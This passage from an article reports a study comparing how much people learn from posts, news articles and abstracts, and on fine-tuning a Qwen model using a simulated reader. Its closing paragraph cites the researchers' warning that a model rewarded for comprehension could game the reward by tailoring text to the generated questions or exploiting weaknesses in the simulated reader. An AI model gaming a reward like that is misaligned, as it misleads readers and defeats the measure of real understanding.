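| Post or thread | 49 | 36 seconds |

The posts were quick to read, but people learned much less from them, probably because they left out facts needed to answer the questions. How much students learned didn't differ significantly between news articles and abstracts, although the articles took almost twice as long to read. The questions came from the abstracts, which may have favoured the abstracts, and readers without a scientific background might have needed the articles' explanations more.

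### Training for comprehension

Soós and colleagues also used comprehension to improve a model's writing. Testing every draft on people would cost too much, so they built a simulated reader. It answers questions about a topic, reads an article, writes a short note of what it remembers, and then answers the same questions using only the note. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the articles that improved the simulated reader's answers.

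People then read articles by this model and by a stronger baseline, a system that wrote news using an AI agent. To allow for what they already knew, the researchers calculated

normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that a reader achieves, so someone who goes from 40% to 85% has a gain of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The average was 0.78 for the fine-tuned model and 0.72 for the baseline, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.048). The simple difference between scores before and after reading was almost the same for both. In a separate test, people preferred the fine-tuned model's articles in 87% of comparisons.

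These results are promising, but it's unclear how much the simulated reader contributed, because the human test compared two different systems and some of the improvement may have come from fine-tuning on good articles. The simulated reader was also poor at predicting which topics people would learn more about.

Soós and colleagues left it to future work to train a model with comprehension as a direct reward. They warn that such a model could learn to tailor its text to the generated questions or exploit weaknesses in the simulated reader. For emails and letters, the reward would also have to include a penalty for reading time, much like the per-word penalty in the fact-counting reward described earlier.
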